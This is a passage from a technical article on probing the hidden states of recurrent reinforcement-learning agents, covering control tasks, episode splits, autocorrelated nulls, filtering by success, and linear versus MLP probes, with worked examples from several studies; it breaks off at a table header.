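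A probe's accuracy falls gradually toward chance as the number of random labels grows past its capacity. Suppose each of the 1,024 ten-bit windows always produced the same state, and these states were scattered at random. A linear probe fitted by least squares would get about 65 per cent of the random labels right, and about 57 per cent if there were 4,096 windows. A control score of 60 per cent is therefore not evidence of an unusual memory.

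In the parity example, a low control score does not rule out that the probe computes parity itself from stored bits. Parity follows a simple rule, and an MLP can learn such a rule from far fewer examples than it needs for 4,096 arbitrary labels. To detect that computation, the experimenter needs to compare parity with an equally difficult rule that has no bearing on the reward, such as the parity of every other bit.

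### Random and shuffled labels at each time step

If the label's frequency changes over the episode, a probe can use the step number to predict the label. The two position controls in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* also apply to agents, with time steps in place of positions. The per-step control gives each step one random label, drawn according to the label frequencies in the real data. The within-step control shuffles the real labels among the episodes at each step.

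The per-step control measures how well the probe can read the step number from the state, and the within-step control measures how much that number helps with the real task. For the half-trained parity agent, the step number alone gave an accuracy of about 62 per cent over the first four steps, so a good probe would also score about 62 per cent on the within-step control. The same probe might approach 100 per cent on the per-step control if the state holds a clear record of time. Only the within-step score shows how much of the real accuracy the step number could explain.

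The language-model results show the same pattern, but more weakly. The results are reported as areas under the ROC curve, averaged over 25 tasks, with chance at 0.5.

| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The probes could recover some information about position, but position barely helped predict the real labels. On one task, which asks the model to judge causes, the probe on Qwen recovered almost nothing, reaching only 0.524 on the real labels, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the random labels and 0.042 against the shuffled ones.

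The random-label column also bears on the effect of context. The study used at most 400 positions per chain, and LLaMA's hidden state has 4,096 units, so by Cover's count a linear probe could have separated any labelling of the positions if each had a single hidden state. The control probes scored only 0.615, probably in large part because each position occurs in many different chains. The penalty on large weights may also have lowered the score, since the control probes reused the one chosen for the real task. A control probe should have its own search for the best settings, because otherwise its low score may come from a penalty that suits different labels.

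When applying the controls to agents, the experimenter should shuffle the training and test episodes separately, as the language-model study did with its folds, so that no label crosses the split. Episodes of unequal length leave few examples at late steps, which makes the shuffle less effective there. A random shuffle leaves one label in place on average, whatever the size of the group, so with three surviving episodes an average of a third of the labels would not move. The shuffle also breaks the continuity of the labels within an episode, which exchanging whole label sequences, as in *Refit the Probe*, preserves.

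The experimenter can also shuffle labels among states that share both the step and the last bit, to test whether the probe detects more than these two together. But labels must vary within each group. At the first step, the last bit is the parity, so every label in a group is the same and shuffling changes nothing. The probe would then score the same on the control task as on the real one, which would make a good probe look worthless.

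### Before the information arrives

A recurrent agent allows a control that ELMo does not, because ELMo processes each sentence in both directions. The agent's hidden state at step t depends only on inputs up to step t. If a piece of information first reaches the agent at step 5, and nothing earlier correlates with it, a probe on the state at step 4 must perform at chance, whatever its capacity. If it does better, the experiment has a leak. The script may have recorded the states one step late, or the same episode may appear in both the training and test sets.

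For example, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that had to develop their own signals to cooperate. Each agent was a GRU with 128 units and had a private state, drawn at random from three values, which it saw only at step 0. To earn reward over the ten steps of an episode, it had to act correctly on both its own private state and its partner's. It learned about its partner only through the partner's messages. Each message was one of seven tokens and arrived one step after it was sent.

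Linear probes recovered an agent's own private state with an accuracy of 1.000 at every step, over ten training runs. Their accuracy on the partner's state rose from 0.334 at step 0, which is chance for three values, to 0.999 by step 2. The probe had the same form and the same three labels at both steps, so its capacity cannot explain the rise, and the information must have come from the messages.

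A control task with random labels would have been of little use here. The agent's own state, its partner's state and a six-valued context that the agent also observes have only 3 × 3 × 6 = 54 combinations, far fewer than the 258 types at which a linear probe on 128 units begins to fail to fit random labels. The timing control works in such a small environment because it doesn't depend on the number of types.

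However, the timing control does not show what the agent has done with the information. A state that only stored the partner's last few tokens would produce the same rise, because the probe itself could learn which token stands for which value.

Wu and Xiao also used timing for another variable, whether a message was corrupted. In some training runs, each agent received an echo of its own previous message, and with a probability of 0.25 the environment replaced the echoed token with a random one. The agent computes its hidden state before the replacement, so the state at that step can't contain information about it. A probe on that state scored 0.700, while a probe on the next step's state, which includes the echo, averaged 0.928.

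The score of 0.700 is below the 0.75 that a probe would get by always answering "not corrupted". Wu and Xiao attribute this to overfitting, with the probe fitting noise because the 128 dimensions contain no useful signal. The gap of 0.228 between the two probes therefore slightly overstates the later probe's improvement, which is 0.178 when measured against the majority-class rate. When Wu and Xiao trained agents without the echo, the gap between the probes disappeared (−0.001).

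The method requires a variable for which the experimenter knows when the agent first receives information. A maze agent's position doesn't qualify, because the first image already contains some information about it, so there is no earlier state to test. The experimenter can sometimes control the timing, for example by having the simulator randomly choose the goal's location at step 5 instead of at the start. The choice must be independent of everything the agent has already seen. Otherwise, a probe could beat chance on the earlier states by using real information about the goal.

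### A recipe for the parity agent

Take Allchin's 128-unit parity agent, with episodes of 16 bits. Let h_t be the agent's hidden state after bit t, and let the target be the parity of the first t bits.

1. Record 6,000 fresh episodes with the agent's weights frozen. Store every hidden state, every bit and who chose it. Use 5,000 whole episodes for training and 1,000 for testing.

2. Count the directions in which the hidden states vary, for example the principal components that together hold 99 per cent of the variance. With 20 directions, a linear probe's capacity is about 42 types. With all 128, it is 258.

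3. Use the last ten bits as the type for a linear probe and the last twelve for an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. Keep only steps at which the window is full, for the real task as well as the control. Then count how many test windows also occur in training. If the agent strongly prefers one bit, check that enough different windows remain.

4. Give each type the label "even" or "odd" by a coin flip, and keep that label in every episode. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels, with its own search for the best settings. Repeat with ten independent sets of labels and report the mean and spread beside the ceiling.

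5. Train one probe with a random label per time step and another with the real labels shuffled among episodes at each step. Shuffle the training and test episodes separately.

6. Train a probe to predict the parity after bit t from h_{t−1}, using only steps at which the coin supplied bit t. The agent's own choices may be predictable from h_{t−1}, but a fair flip is not. With steps 10 to 16 there are about 3,500 such test cases, so the accuracy should fall between 48.3 and 51.7 per cent in 95 out of 100 repetitions.

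Suppose a linear probe scores 90 per cent on parity, 56 per cent on the random labels for ten-bit windows and 51 per cent on the labels shuffled within each step. Neither the clock nor a memorised table of recent inputs can explain the 90 per cent. If an MLP scores 97 per cent on parity and 94 per cent on its twelve-bit control, the state evidently holds a detailed record of recent bits, and the MLP could have computed much of the parity from it. The agent may still keep a running count, but the linear probe is better evidence of that. If the probe on h_{t−1} scores 60 per cent, the most likely cause is a recording script that is off by one step, and the other scores mean little until the experimenter has corrected it.

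## Correlated time steps, episode splits and the agent's own behaviour

A control task with well-chosen types measures how easily a probe can memorise labels. Trajectory data can still inflate the score on the real task, because the steps of an episode depend on one another and the agent's choices determine which steps occur.

### Neighbouring steps in the training and test data

Suppose a maze agent has to remember the location of a goal that stays in one place for the whole episode. Every step of the episode then has the same label. If the experimenter pools the steps of all episodes and puts a random 20 per cent of them in the test set, the probability that at least one of a test step's two neighbours is in the training set is 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent. That neighbour has the same label and almost the same hidden state. A flexible probe can therefore copy the label of the closest training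 state, even if the agent never stored the goal. The hidden state only has to contain some trace that distinguishes one episode from another, such as the colour of the walls.

A control task that assigns random labels to short input windows doesn't detect this. The window changes at every step, so the random label of a neighbouring step usually doesn't help the probe, and control accuracy stays low. Accuracy on the real task rises, so selectivity rises too.

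The remedy is to assign whole episodes to the training or the test set, as Allchin did. *Refit the Probe* splits its sequences 80/20 before pooling the positions, and standardises the states with means and variances computed from the training set alone. The same rule applies to the folds used to choose the penalty on large weights. If a test needs matched examples, the split should come before the matching, as it does in *Refit the Probe*, which matches bracket sequences on their symbol counts and last four symbols.

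Separate episodes can also be nearly identical. If a simulator draws from 100 maze layouts, a new episode in a familiar layout repeats many old views, and a probe can learn which square each view belongs to. The experimenter should then split by layout, or by the random seed that generates it. In the drone study described earlier, the drone flies each seed twice, once with an override and once without, so both flights with the same seed have to be on the same side of the split.

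How strict the split should be depends on the claim. Mirowski and colleagues asked whether an agent's state encoded its position in one maze, so new episodes in that maze are a fair test. Splitting by maze layout tests whether one probe can read position in any maze. An agent could fail that test by encoding position differently in each maze.

### Chance correlations between slow series

Splitting by episode is of little use when the data consist of one or a few long episodes. Two slowly changing series often rise and fall together by chance. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, traces the term "nonsense correlation" to the statistician G. Udny Yule, who in 1926 described an apparent correlation between mortality rates and the share of marriages conducted by the Church of England. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* opens with a satirical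 finding from 2021 that 70 per cent of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate when each series is a first-order autoregression, in which every value is a fraction r of the previous one plus fresh noise. Values k steps apart then have a correlation of r^k. If two such series are unrelated and have coefficients r1 and r2, the variance of their measured correlation over n steps is approximately

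(1/n) · (1 + 2 Σ_{k≥1} (r1 r2)^k) = (1/n) · (1 + r1 r2)/(1 − r1 r2)

With independent samples it would be 1/n. The effective sample size is therefore

n_eff = n · (1 − r1 r2)/(1 + r1 r2)

With both coefficients at 0.95, 1,000 steps are equivalent to about 51 independent samples, and with both at 0.99, to about ten. A correlation of 0.2 is more than six standard errors from zero with 1,000 independent samples, but only 1.4 with 51.

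Because the formula depends on the product r1 r2, the problem disappears if either series is uncorrelated from one step to the next. The running parity of fair coin flips is uncorrelated in this way, so all 1,000 steps count, however slowly the hidden state drifts. An agent's position or its distance from a goal changes much more slowly than parity. The formula also covers only one hidden unit and one target. A probe can combine 128 units, which gives it many more chances to find a sum that happens to drift with the target.

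Harris shows that an ordinary significance test can fail badly when time steps are correlated. He simulated ten neurons over 200 trials, with slowly drifting firing rates, and generated a behavioural variable independently of them. He then predicted the variable from the neurons by linear regression. The usual F-test, which assumes independent time steps, was significant in all 1,000 simulations, both when the variable switched between two values and when it was continuous.

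Harris defines a genuine correlation as one that holds across repetitions of the experiment with the same prediction weights. Fitting a probe on some episodes and testing it on others meets this standard if there are enough episodes, but cutting one long episode into training and test blocks does not. Harris lists cross-validation among the methods that produced false positives in up to 100 per cent of his simulations.

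Splitting the data by episode does not remove a trend that all episodes share. If an agent usually walks towards its goal, its distance from the goal falls as the step number rises, and this correlation is genuine by Harris's definition. The within-step control described earlier shows how much of the probe's score this correlation could explain.

### Nulls that keep the time structure

A null shows how well the probe would score if the labels had no connection with the hidden states. Shuffling individual steps makes the null too weak, because it turns a slowly changing series of labels into a rapidly changing one, which rarely matches the hidden states by chance. The null should keep the labels within each series in order.

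If the simulator generates the label at random, it can generate new label sequences from the same distribution. The experimenter fits a probe to each new sequence and counts how often this probe scores as well as the one fitted to the real sequence. Harris calls this the pseudosession method. It works with any score, even one measured on the training data, because the probes fitted to the new sequences can overfit just as much. The method requires a label that the agent doesn't influence, so it suits a goal that jumps at random times but not the agent's position.

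For position, the experimenter can pair the hidden states of one episode with the whole sequence of positions from another. This null requires independent episodes recorded under the same conditions. Harris recommends at least five recordings, which allow 120 arrangements, and warns against mixing subjects, because differences between them can create a correlation. Mixing an agent's training checkpoints would cause the same problem. If an early checkpoint stays near the start and a later one reaches the far rooms, a probe can roughly predict position by telling the checkpoints apart, so the swaps should stay within one checkpoint. The sequences also need equal lengths, and trimming them can introduce a bias if successful episodes end sooner.

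The parity control in *Refit the Probe*, described earlier, is a null of this kind. The study ran it with ten permutations and three training seeds, as it did for two other tasks, tracking the nesting depth of brackets and tracking the running product of a sequence of permutations. Its networks, which include LSTMs and GRUs, learned their tasks from correct labels rather than from reward. The baseline in the table is the accuracy achievable from position in the sequence alone.

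| Task | Possible labels | Position baseline | Control probes | Real probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | 99.97–100% |
| Bracket depth | 11 | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
| Permutation product | 6 | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% for the transformer, near 100% for the rest |

The bracket task shows why the baseline has to take position into account. Every sequence starts with an opening bracket and leaves enough room at the end to close all open ones, so position alone gives a good deal of information about depth. Swapping whole sequences preserves this pattern, so the real probe's 100 per cent should be compared with the 24 per cent obtained this way, rather than the 9 per cent expected from guessing uniformly among the 11 depths.

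These controls also check for leaks. Bracket depth changes by one at each step, so a neighbouring step reveals a lot about the label, even after a swap. If neighbouring steps had been on both sides of the split, a control probe could have used them to beat the baseline. A control that shuffled individual steps would not have detected such a leak.

With a single long episode, there are no other episodes to swap labels with. A common alternative is the circular shift, which moves the labels along by some number of steps and puts those that run past the end back at the start. It is valid only if the shifted series is statistically indistinguishable from the original. That might be true of an agent patrolling a loop, recorded over whole laps from a random starting point. Most episodes run from a start to a goal, so the shifted labels contain a jump that no real episode has. In Harris's simulations,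 circular shifting is another of the methods with false-positive rates of up to 100 per cent.

Harris recommends a linear shift instead, which has no wrap-around. The experimenter compares the middle part of the labels with the hidden states from the same period, and then with those from up to N steps earlier or later. Let m be the number of shifts, including zero, for which the association is at least as strong as for the unshifted data. The test rejects the null at level α if m ≤ α(N + 1). With N = 19 and α = 0.05, the unshifted association has to be stronger than all the others. In Harris's simulations of unrelated series, this test gave false positives in 2.7 to 2.9 per cent of cases. It detected every genuine correlation with the switching variable and 89 per cent of those with the continuous one.

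The linear shift requires one of the two series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. A hidden state that starts every episode from the same vector isn't stationary at first, but in a continuing task the experimenter can let the agent run for a random time before recording. The shifts should also be longer than the agent's memory. If h_t contains the agent's position three steps ago as clearly as its present one, the probe scores just as well after a shift of three steps, and the test can miss a genuine result.

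### Probing only the successful episodes

Filtering episodes by outcome can create a correlation that an episode split doesn't remove. Suppose coin flips supply the first 15 bits of a parity episode and the agent chooses the last, winning if the total number of 1s is even. The agent remembers the first bit and repeats it at the end, without counting. Across all episodes, the first bit is independent of the parity after 15 bits, so a probe for that parity scores 50 per cent. But the agent wins only when the first bit is 1 and that parity is odd, or the first bit is 0 and the parity is even. If the experimenter keeps only the winning episodes, the stored bit therefore matches the parity every time. A probe would score 100 per cent on held-out wins, and swapping labels among those wins would make the result look highly significant.

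A result in *ALER* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern. The agent combines an LSTM with a separate slot memory. In one task, it sees a cue at the start of a corridor indicating whether to turn left or right at the end. Along the corridor it may cross symbols, called runes, that reverse the required turn, cancel the next rune or repeat the last one. The team recorded 128 episodes from each of three trained agents, split them by episode and fitted linear probes to the states at the junction. Probes on the LSTM's h_t predicted the required turn with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on all episodes, and 0.87 when the team fitted and tested them on successful episodes only. For the vector passed to the policy, which mixes h_t with what the agent retrieves from the slots, the corresponding accuracies were 0.64 and 0.89.

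Success in this task means making the required turn, so the label matches the action taken in every successful episode. The filter removes the only episodes in which they differ. The 0.87 could therefore reflect either a record of the required turn or the agent's decision.

The agent's decision alone could account for both scores. Suppose a probe reads the chosen turn correctly 87 per cent of the time, and the agent makes the required turn with probability p and the opposite turn otherwise. The probe's output then matches the required turn with probability 0.87p + 0.13(1 − p), which is 0.70 if p is about 0.77.

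However, Shchendrigin and colleagues report a success rate of 1.00 for these agents on 300 other episodes. At that rate, the filter would remove almost nothing, so it could hardly raise the accuracy by 17 points. Each agent contributed only 32 test episodes, so the scores are rough, but the rise is about three standard errors. Either the agents did much worse in the probe episodes, or something besides the filter changed.

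The perfect success rate is also a reason to doubt that the 0.64 measures what the policy's input contains. The policy chooses the turn from this vector alone, so if it always turns correctly, the vector must determine the required turn. The policy extracts the turn with two hidden layers, whereas the probe is linear and had only 96 training episodes for 256 features.

A better analysis keeps the failures and reports them separately. When the agent turns the wrong way, the required turn and the chosen turn are opposites, so the probe's predictions show which of the two it decodes. If there are too few failures, the experimenter can probe the state a few steps before the junction, where the next action is to walk forward.

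Shchendrigin and colleagues take more care with another variable, the cue from the previous corridor in a maze with many corridors. They keep all episodes, successful or not, balance the four combinations of previous and current cue in both the training and test data, and fit a separate probe for each value of the current cue. The probes on h_t reach 0.99, compared with 0.48 for labels shuffled within each group.

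Pooling all time steps also biases the sample toward long episodes, even without a filter. An episode in which the agent wanders for 200 steps contributes 20 times as many states as one in which it reaches the goal in ten. Unless the experimenter gives each episode the same weight, the probe's score mostly reflects episodes in which the agent was lost.

### Lost information or a probe that no longer fits

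A probe can also fail on new behaviour even when the hidden state still contains the variable. In the maze with many corridors, Shchendrigin and colleagues fitted probes to h_t at corridor length 20 and tested them at length 50 without refitting. They also fitted new probes at length 50.

| Variable | Probe fitted at length 20 | Probe fitted at length 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Current cue | 0.95 | 1.00 |
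| Previous cue | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The agent still stored the previous cue in the longer corridors, but in a form that the old probe could not read, so the first column alone would make it seem that the agent had forgotten the cue. Actions from random play or any other outside source can change the hidden states in the same way.

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* tries to separate the two explanations for its drone controller, an LSTM with 64 units. In each interrupted flight, a supervisor takes over the steering for 10 or 20 steps. During that time the LSTM keeps updating from what the drone observes, but the drone does not carry out the actions the LSTM proposes. A reference flight from the same seed has no interruption.

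On the reference flights, the probe for the distance to the nearest intruding aircraft scored 0.72 out of a possible 1. The scores for that distance 10 and 30 steps later were 0.70 and 0.69. The study presents this as evidence that the state contains short-term predictions. But the distance changes gradually, so a probe that recovers its present value already predicts much of its future value. A baseline that predicts the future distance from the true present distance would show how much the state adds.

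If the reference probe does worse on the interrupted flights, the LSTM may have lost information or may encode it differently. The study therefore uses two further measures. The corrected gap is the drop in score minus the effect of the changed encoding, which the study estimates from the extra error the reference probe makes on interrupted states. The within-arm gap compares the scores of two probes, one fitted to each kind of flight.

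Suppose the reference probe scores 0.80 on reference flights and 0.55 on interrupted ones, and a new probe fitted to the interrupted flights scores 0.70 on them. Refitting recovers 0.15 of the 0.25 drop, and the remaining 0.10 is the within-arm gap. If the corrected gap uses the new probe to measure the extra error, it is also 0.10. The two gaps can differ only if the study estimates that error in another way, which is not clear from its description.

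The gaps were mostly positive when averaged over steps 15 to 60 after the agent regained control. The corrected gaps were largest and most consistent for the agent's next action and for past quantities, such as earlier positions. They were generally smaller for current quantities, which the agent can work out again from new observations. This pattern fits a loss of memory better than a change of encoding, because there is no obvious reason why a change of encoding would affect current quantities less.

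Larger gaps were also associated with more failures later in the flight. In the quarter of flights with the smallest corrected gaps, 39 per cent failed although their reference flights succeeded, compared with 54 per cent in the quarter with the largest gaps. The association remained after the study controlled for the drone's displacement, heading error and distance from the nearest intruder when it regained control. In a separate test, placing the LSTM state from an interrupted flight into the matching reference flight raised the collision rate by 4.6 per cent, although the drone's position was unchanged.

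But refitting does not make the two kinds of flight equivalent, because the drones follow different routes after the interruption, and some variables may be harder to infer along one route than the other. When both LSTMs received identical observations, the difference between their states kept shrinking. In the actual flights it shrank much less, because different actions led to different observations. Part of the lasting gap may therefore come from what happened after the override.

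The study also excludes pairs in which either drone collided during the override or within 15 steps of its end. This avoids attributing the supervisor's mistakes to the agent, but it may also remove the flights with the most disrupted memory, which would make the measured gaps too small. All the probes are linear, so a variable they can no longer recover may still be in the state in a nonlinear form.

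## Linear and MLP probes: when the probe does the computation

An MLP probe can find variables stored nonlinearly, which the drone study's linear probes would miss, but it can also compute a variable the state doesn't store from other information in it. For example, if a state stores only two bits, each linearly, an MLP probe can compute their XOR, but a linear probe can't.

### Two stored bits

Suppose the hidden state stores the last two bits, b1 and b2, each as +1 or −1, and the probe has to predict their parity, that is, whether they differ. The four combinations form the corners of a square, with the two combinations of differing bits at opposite corners. A linear probe divides the square with one straight line, which can put at most three corners on the correct side. If the four combinations are equally common, the probe's accuracy is therefore at most 75 per cent. It may be lower in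 practice, because fitting a logistic regression to perfectly balanced data gives zero weights and chance accuracy.

An MLP with two ReLU units solves the task. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so

ReLU(b1 − b2) + ReLU(b2 − b1) = |b1 − b2|

The sum is 0 if the bits agree and 2 if they differ, so the output layer only has to place a threshold between the two values. The probe does all of this computation on two bits that the agent has merely copied.

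The control task treats each combination as a type and gives it a random label, "same" or "different". By Cover's count, a line can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings, and on the other two it classifies three of the four combinations correctly. Linear control accuracy therefore averages (14 × 100 + 2 × 75)/16 = 96.9 per cent. An MLP with two ReLU units can reproduce all 16, so its control accuracy is 100 per cent.

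Suppose the agent also computes the product b1·b2, which is −1 exactly when the bits differ, and stores it as a third number. A linear probe can read the answer from that number alone. The four combinations are now the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any set of corners from the rest, so the linear probe also reproduces all 16 random labellings.

| State stores | Probe | Target | Control | Selectivity |
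|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, b2 | Linear | 75% | 96.9% | −21.9 |
| b1, b2 | MLP | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| b1, b2, b1·b2 | Linear | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| b1, b2, b1·b2 | MLP | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Selectivity is zero both for the MLP probe that computes the answer and for the linear probe that reads it directly from the state, because with only four types, any probe that can do the real task can also do the control task. Linear probe accuracy does distinguish the two agents. It reaches 100 per cent only when the state contains the product, because no weighted sum of b1 and b2 can replace it.

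A perfect linear score therefore shows that the network has combined the two bits, but not that it represents parity itself. The state might instead have four units, each active for one of the four combinations, and a linear probe could compute parity by adding the two units for differing bits. A linear probe can't distinguish this code from the one with the product, because each is a linear transformation of the other. For eight bits, however, one unit per combination would require 256 units, twice as many as the parity agent has.

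An untrained network can also combine bits by accident. A unit that outputs tanh(b1 + b2 + 1) gives 0.76 when the bits differ, 0.995 when both are +1 and −0.76 when both are −1. A linear probe needs only this unit, b1 and b2 to reach 100 per cent accuracy, so even a perfect linear score needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network.

### The case for a linear probe

Many agents choose their actions with a linear policy head, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the entries of h_t. The parity agent has only two actions, 0 and 1, so with a linear head it could not base its choice on the parity of two bits that the state stores only as b1 and b2. If an MLP probe finds the parity in such a state and a linear probe does not, the agent cannot use that parity to choose its present action.

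A linear probe can also do little computation of its own. On a 128-unit state it has 129 parameters, compared with 130,001 for an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, and it computes only a weighted sum of the units plus a bias. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective they tested, even after tuning the MLPs. But when there are few types, a linear probe can still memorise their labels, as Cover's count implies.

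There is also a theoretical case that favours linear probes, in which the linear filter of Zhao and colleagues holds the belief as logits. They extend the filter to environments in which the agent's actions affect the transitions. A linear probe on such a filter would recover the log-odds of a two-valued variable perfectly.

If a hidden state encoded the log-odds linearly, a linear probe could recover the log-odds exactly, but not the probability. With log-odds spread evenly between −6 and 6, the best linear fit would explain 93 per cent of the variance in the probability, while a good MLP would explain nearly all of it. This difference would come entirely from the experimenter's choice to probe for the probability instead of the log-odds.

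### The case for an MLP probe

Some agents have nonlinear heads. The policy in *ALER*, for example, has two hidden layers. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) freezes the recurrent layers and trains only other parts of the agent, including nonlinear layers that process the recurrent output. These agents still solved the partially observable tasks in the study, which covered a limited set of benchmarks. In such an agent, the trained layers may do much of the computation, and a linear probe on the frozen state could miss information that they use.

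Even an agent with a linear head may store a variable in one form and convert it to another later. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens and repeat them in order. The output layer was linear, and the training signal was the correct sequence rather than a reward.

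Networks with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of the sequences without error, and those with 64 units repeated 97 per cent. The team then looked for a separate linear subspace for the token at each position. To test a candidate, they replaced its contents with those from another sequence and checked whether the network produced the intended mixture of the two sequences. This worked every time in networks with 1,024 units, and never in those with 48 or 64.

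The small networks instead stored each position's token at a different order of magnitude. The team swapped tokens by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to position. Networks with 48 units then produced the intended sequence 83 per cent of the time, and those with 64 units did so 87 per cent of the time.

Let h be the single number b1 + 0.1·b2, with both bits again +1 or −1. Its four possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, for which b2 is −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. A linear probe for b2 can only apply one threshold to h, which classifies at most three of the four values correctly, so its accuracy is at most 75 per cent, while a small MLP reaches 100 per cent.

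These are the same accuracies as in the earlier example, where the state held b1 and b2 and the MLP computed the parity. Here the agent has stored b2, and the MLP only recovers it. A gap between linear and MLP accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the probe computes a variable or the agent stores it nonlinearly.

Sometimes a better target removes the need for an MLP. An agent may store its heading θ as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If all headings are equally common, a linear probe for θ explains only 61 per cent of the variance, although the state determines the heading exactly. Linear probes for cos θ and sin θ would predict both coordinates exactly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* trains separate probes for the two coordinates and reconstructs the angle from their predictions.

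### Restraining an MLP

An experimenter who suspects that information is stored nonlinearly needs an MLP that can find it without memorising too much. To limit memorisation, Hewitt and Liang tried smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples, weight decay, dropout and early stopping. Their part-of-speech results on ELMo's first layer depended heavily on these settings.

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
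|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly lowered selectivity here and did not reliably help elsewhere. The linear probe also had more capacity than it needed, since its accuracy hardly fell at rank 10, where it compresses each vector to ten numbers before choosing a tag.

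The effects of the other methods depended on the task. Training on fewer sentences made the tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary labels, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the real grammatical-parent task. Weight decay worked better for that task, raising the selectivity of the MLP with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 while its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 90.5 per cent.

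Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, because MLPs remained the most accurate probes on this task even after tuning. Their evidence is mixed. The tuned bilinear probe reached 91.0 per cent accuracy, higher than the tuned MLP with one hidden layer. Only the MLP with two hidden layers was more accurate, at 92.8 per cent, and its selectivity was just 3.0.

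For an agent, a small hidden layer has a further weakness, since it restricts memorising much more than computing. Ten units cannot hold arbitrary labels for thousands of input windows, but eight are enough to compute the parity of eight stored bits. If s is the number of 1s among them, the sum

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(s − 7)

is 0 whenever s is even and 1 whenever it is odd. Training may not find these weights, but nothing about the size of the probe rules them out. High accuracy on parity and low accuracy on random labels are therefore weaker evidence from a ten-unit MLP than from a linear probe.

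Poor training can also make an MLP probe score too low. An MLP with enough hidden units can represent anything that a linear probe can, but in one comparison in *Refit the Probe*, on the second layer of a transformer, the MLP scored 0.525 and the linear probe scored 0.560. A low MLP score may reflect a poor fit, so the experimenter should train each MLP from several random starts.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, uses the control task to reject MLP probe results with selectivity below 0.05. The probe counts as correct if the right token is among its ten best guesses. In one case the probe scored 0.912 and its control 0.346, while two read-outs that rely on the model's own output layer scored only 0.081, so the MLP had found something that the simpler methods missed.

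On a task about the colours of objects, the MLP scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on six models. The control scored at least as high on each model, between 0.88 and 0.99, so the study rejected the result. Memorisation is unlikely to explain such high control scores, since the test inputs did not occur in training. The scoring rule allows ten guesses, which probably cover most of the answers because there are few common colours. If so, the control scores were high because of lenient scoring rather than a powerful probe.

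### Decoding the map of a maze

Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) deliberately chose a large MLP probe for Memory Maze, an influential benchmark for agent memory that they introduced in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. In Memory Maze, an agent sees a randomly generated maze in first-person view and has to return repeatedly to coloured objects. One of the models the researchers probed was the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the world model inside the Dreamer agent. The data were off-policy, collected by a scripted planner that walked to random points in each maze.

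The probe had to predict which squares of a 9 × 9 maze were walls. It was an MLP with four hidden layers of 1,024 units each and more than five million weights in total. Pasukonis and colleagues scored it only on the second half of each 1,000-step episode, after the model had had time to see most of the maze. A constant guess got 80.8 per cent of the squares right. A probe on an encoding of the current image got 84.1 per cent, and a probe on the best RSSM got 94.0 per cent.

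A linear probe did poorly. Accuracy improved with each added layer up to four, and further layers helped little. The probe needed the extra layers mainly because the wall map uses fixed coordinates for the whole maze. The model cannot know these coordinates from first-person images, so the team gave the probe the agent's position and orientation as extra inputs.

To classify a given square as wall or not, the probe then has to read different parts of the state depending on where the agent stands. A linear probe can add a contribution from the position to one from the state, but it cannot use the position to choose which part of the state to read. The MLP was therefore partly computing a change of coordinates that the target required.

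A map centred on the agent would have removed part of that work. The benchmark's other target, the objects' locations relative to the agent, uses such coordinates. On this target, the mean squared error was 23.9 for a constant guess, 17.2 for the current image and 6.2 for the best RSSM.

Pasukonis and colleagues considered the objection that a probe this large might reconstruct the map from any record of past observations. They replied that extra layers did not help, and that the same probe on an untrained RSSM scored only marginally above the constant guess. The first reply is weak, because accuracy would also level off once the probe had computed everything it could from the state. The second shows that the probe cannot reconstruct the map from just any recurrent state, but the untrained RSSM may have retained too little information about past observations. A harder test would use a state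 that records past views in detail without assembling them into a map.

### A wider view or a more powerful probe

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) compares two very different probes on the memory of FloWM, a world model that tracks blocks sliding around a room. The memory is a grid of 33 × 33 cells centred on the agent, with 256 features in each cell. FloWM keeps five copies of this grid, one for each velocity built into the model, and shifts each copy by its velocity.

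The model received 70 frames and then predicted another 70 steps from the agent's actions alone. At each predicted step, the probe had to predict the exact cell of every block, for which random guessing succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The small probe applied one linear map to the features of each cell separately. The large probe was a convolutional network that took the whole grid as input and had more than half as many parameters as FloWM.

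| Probe | Parameters | Blocks in view | Blocks out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
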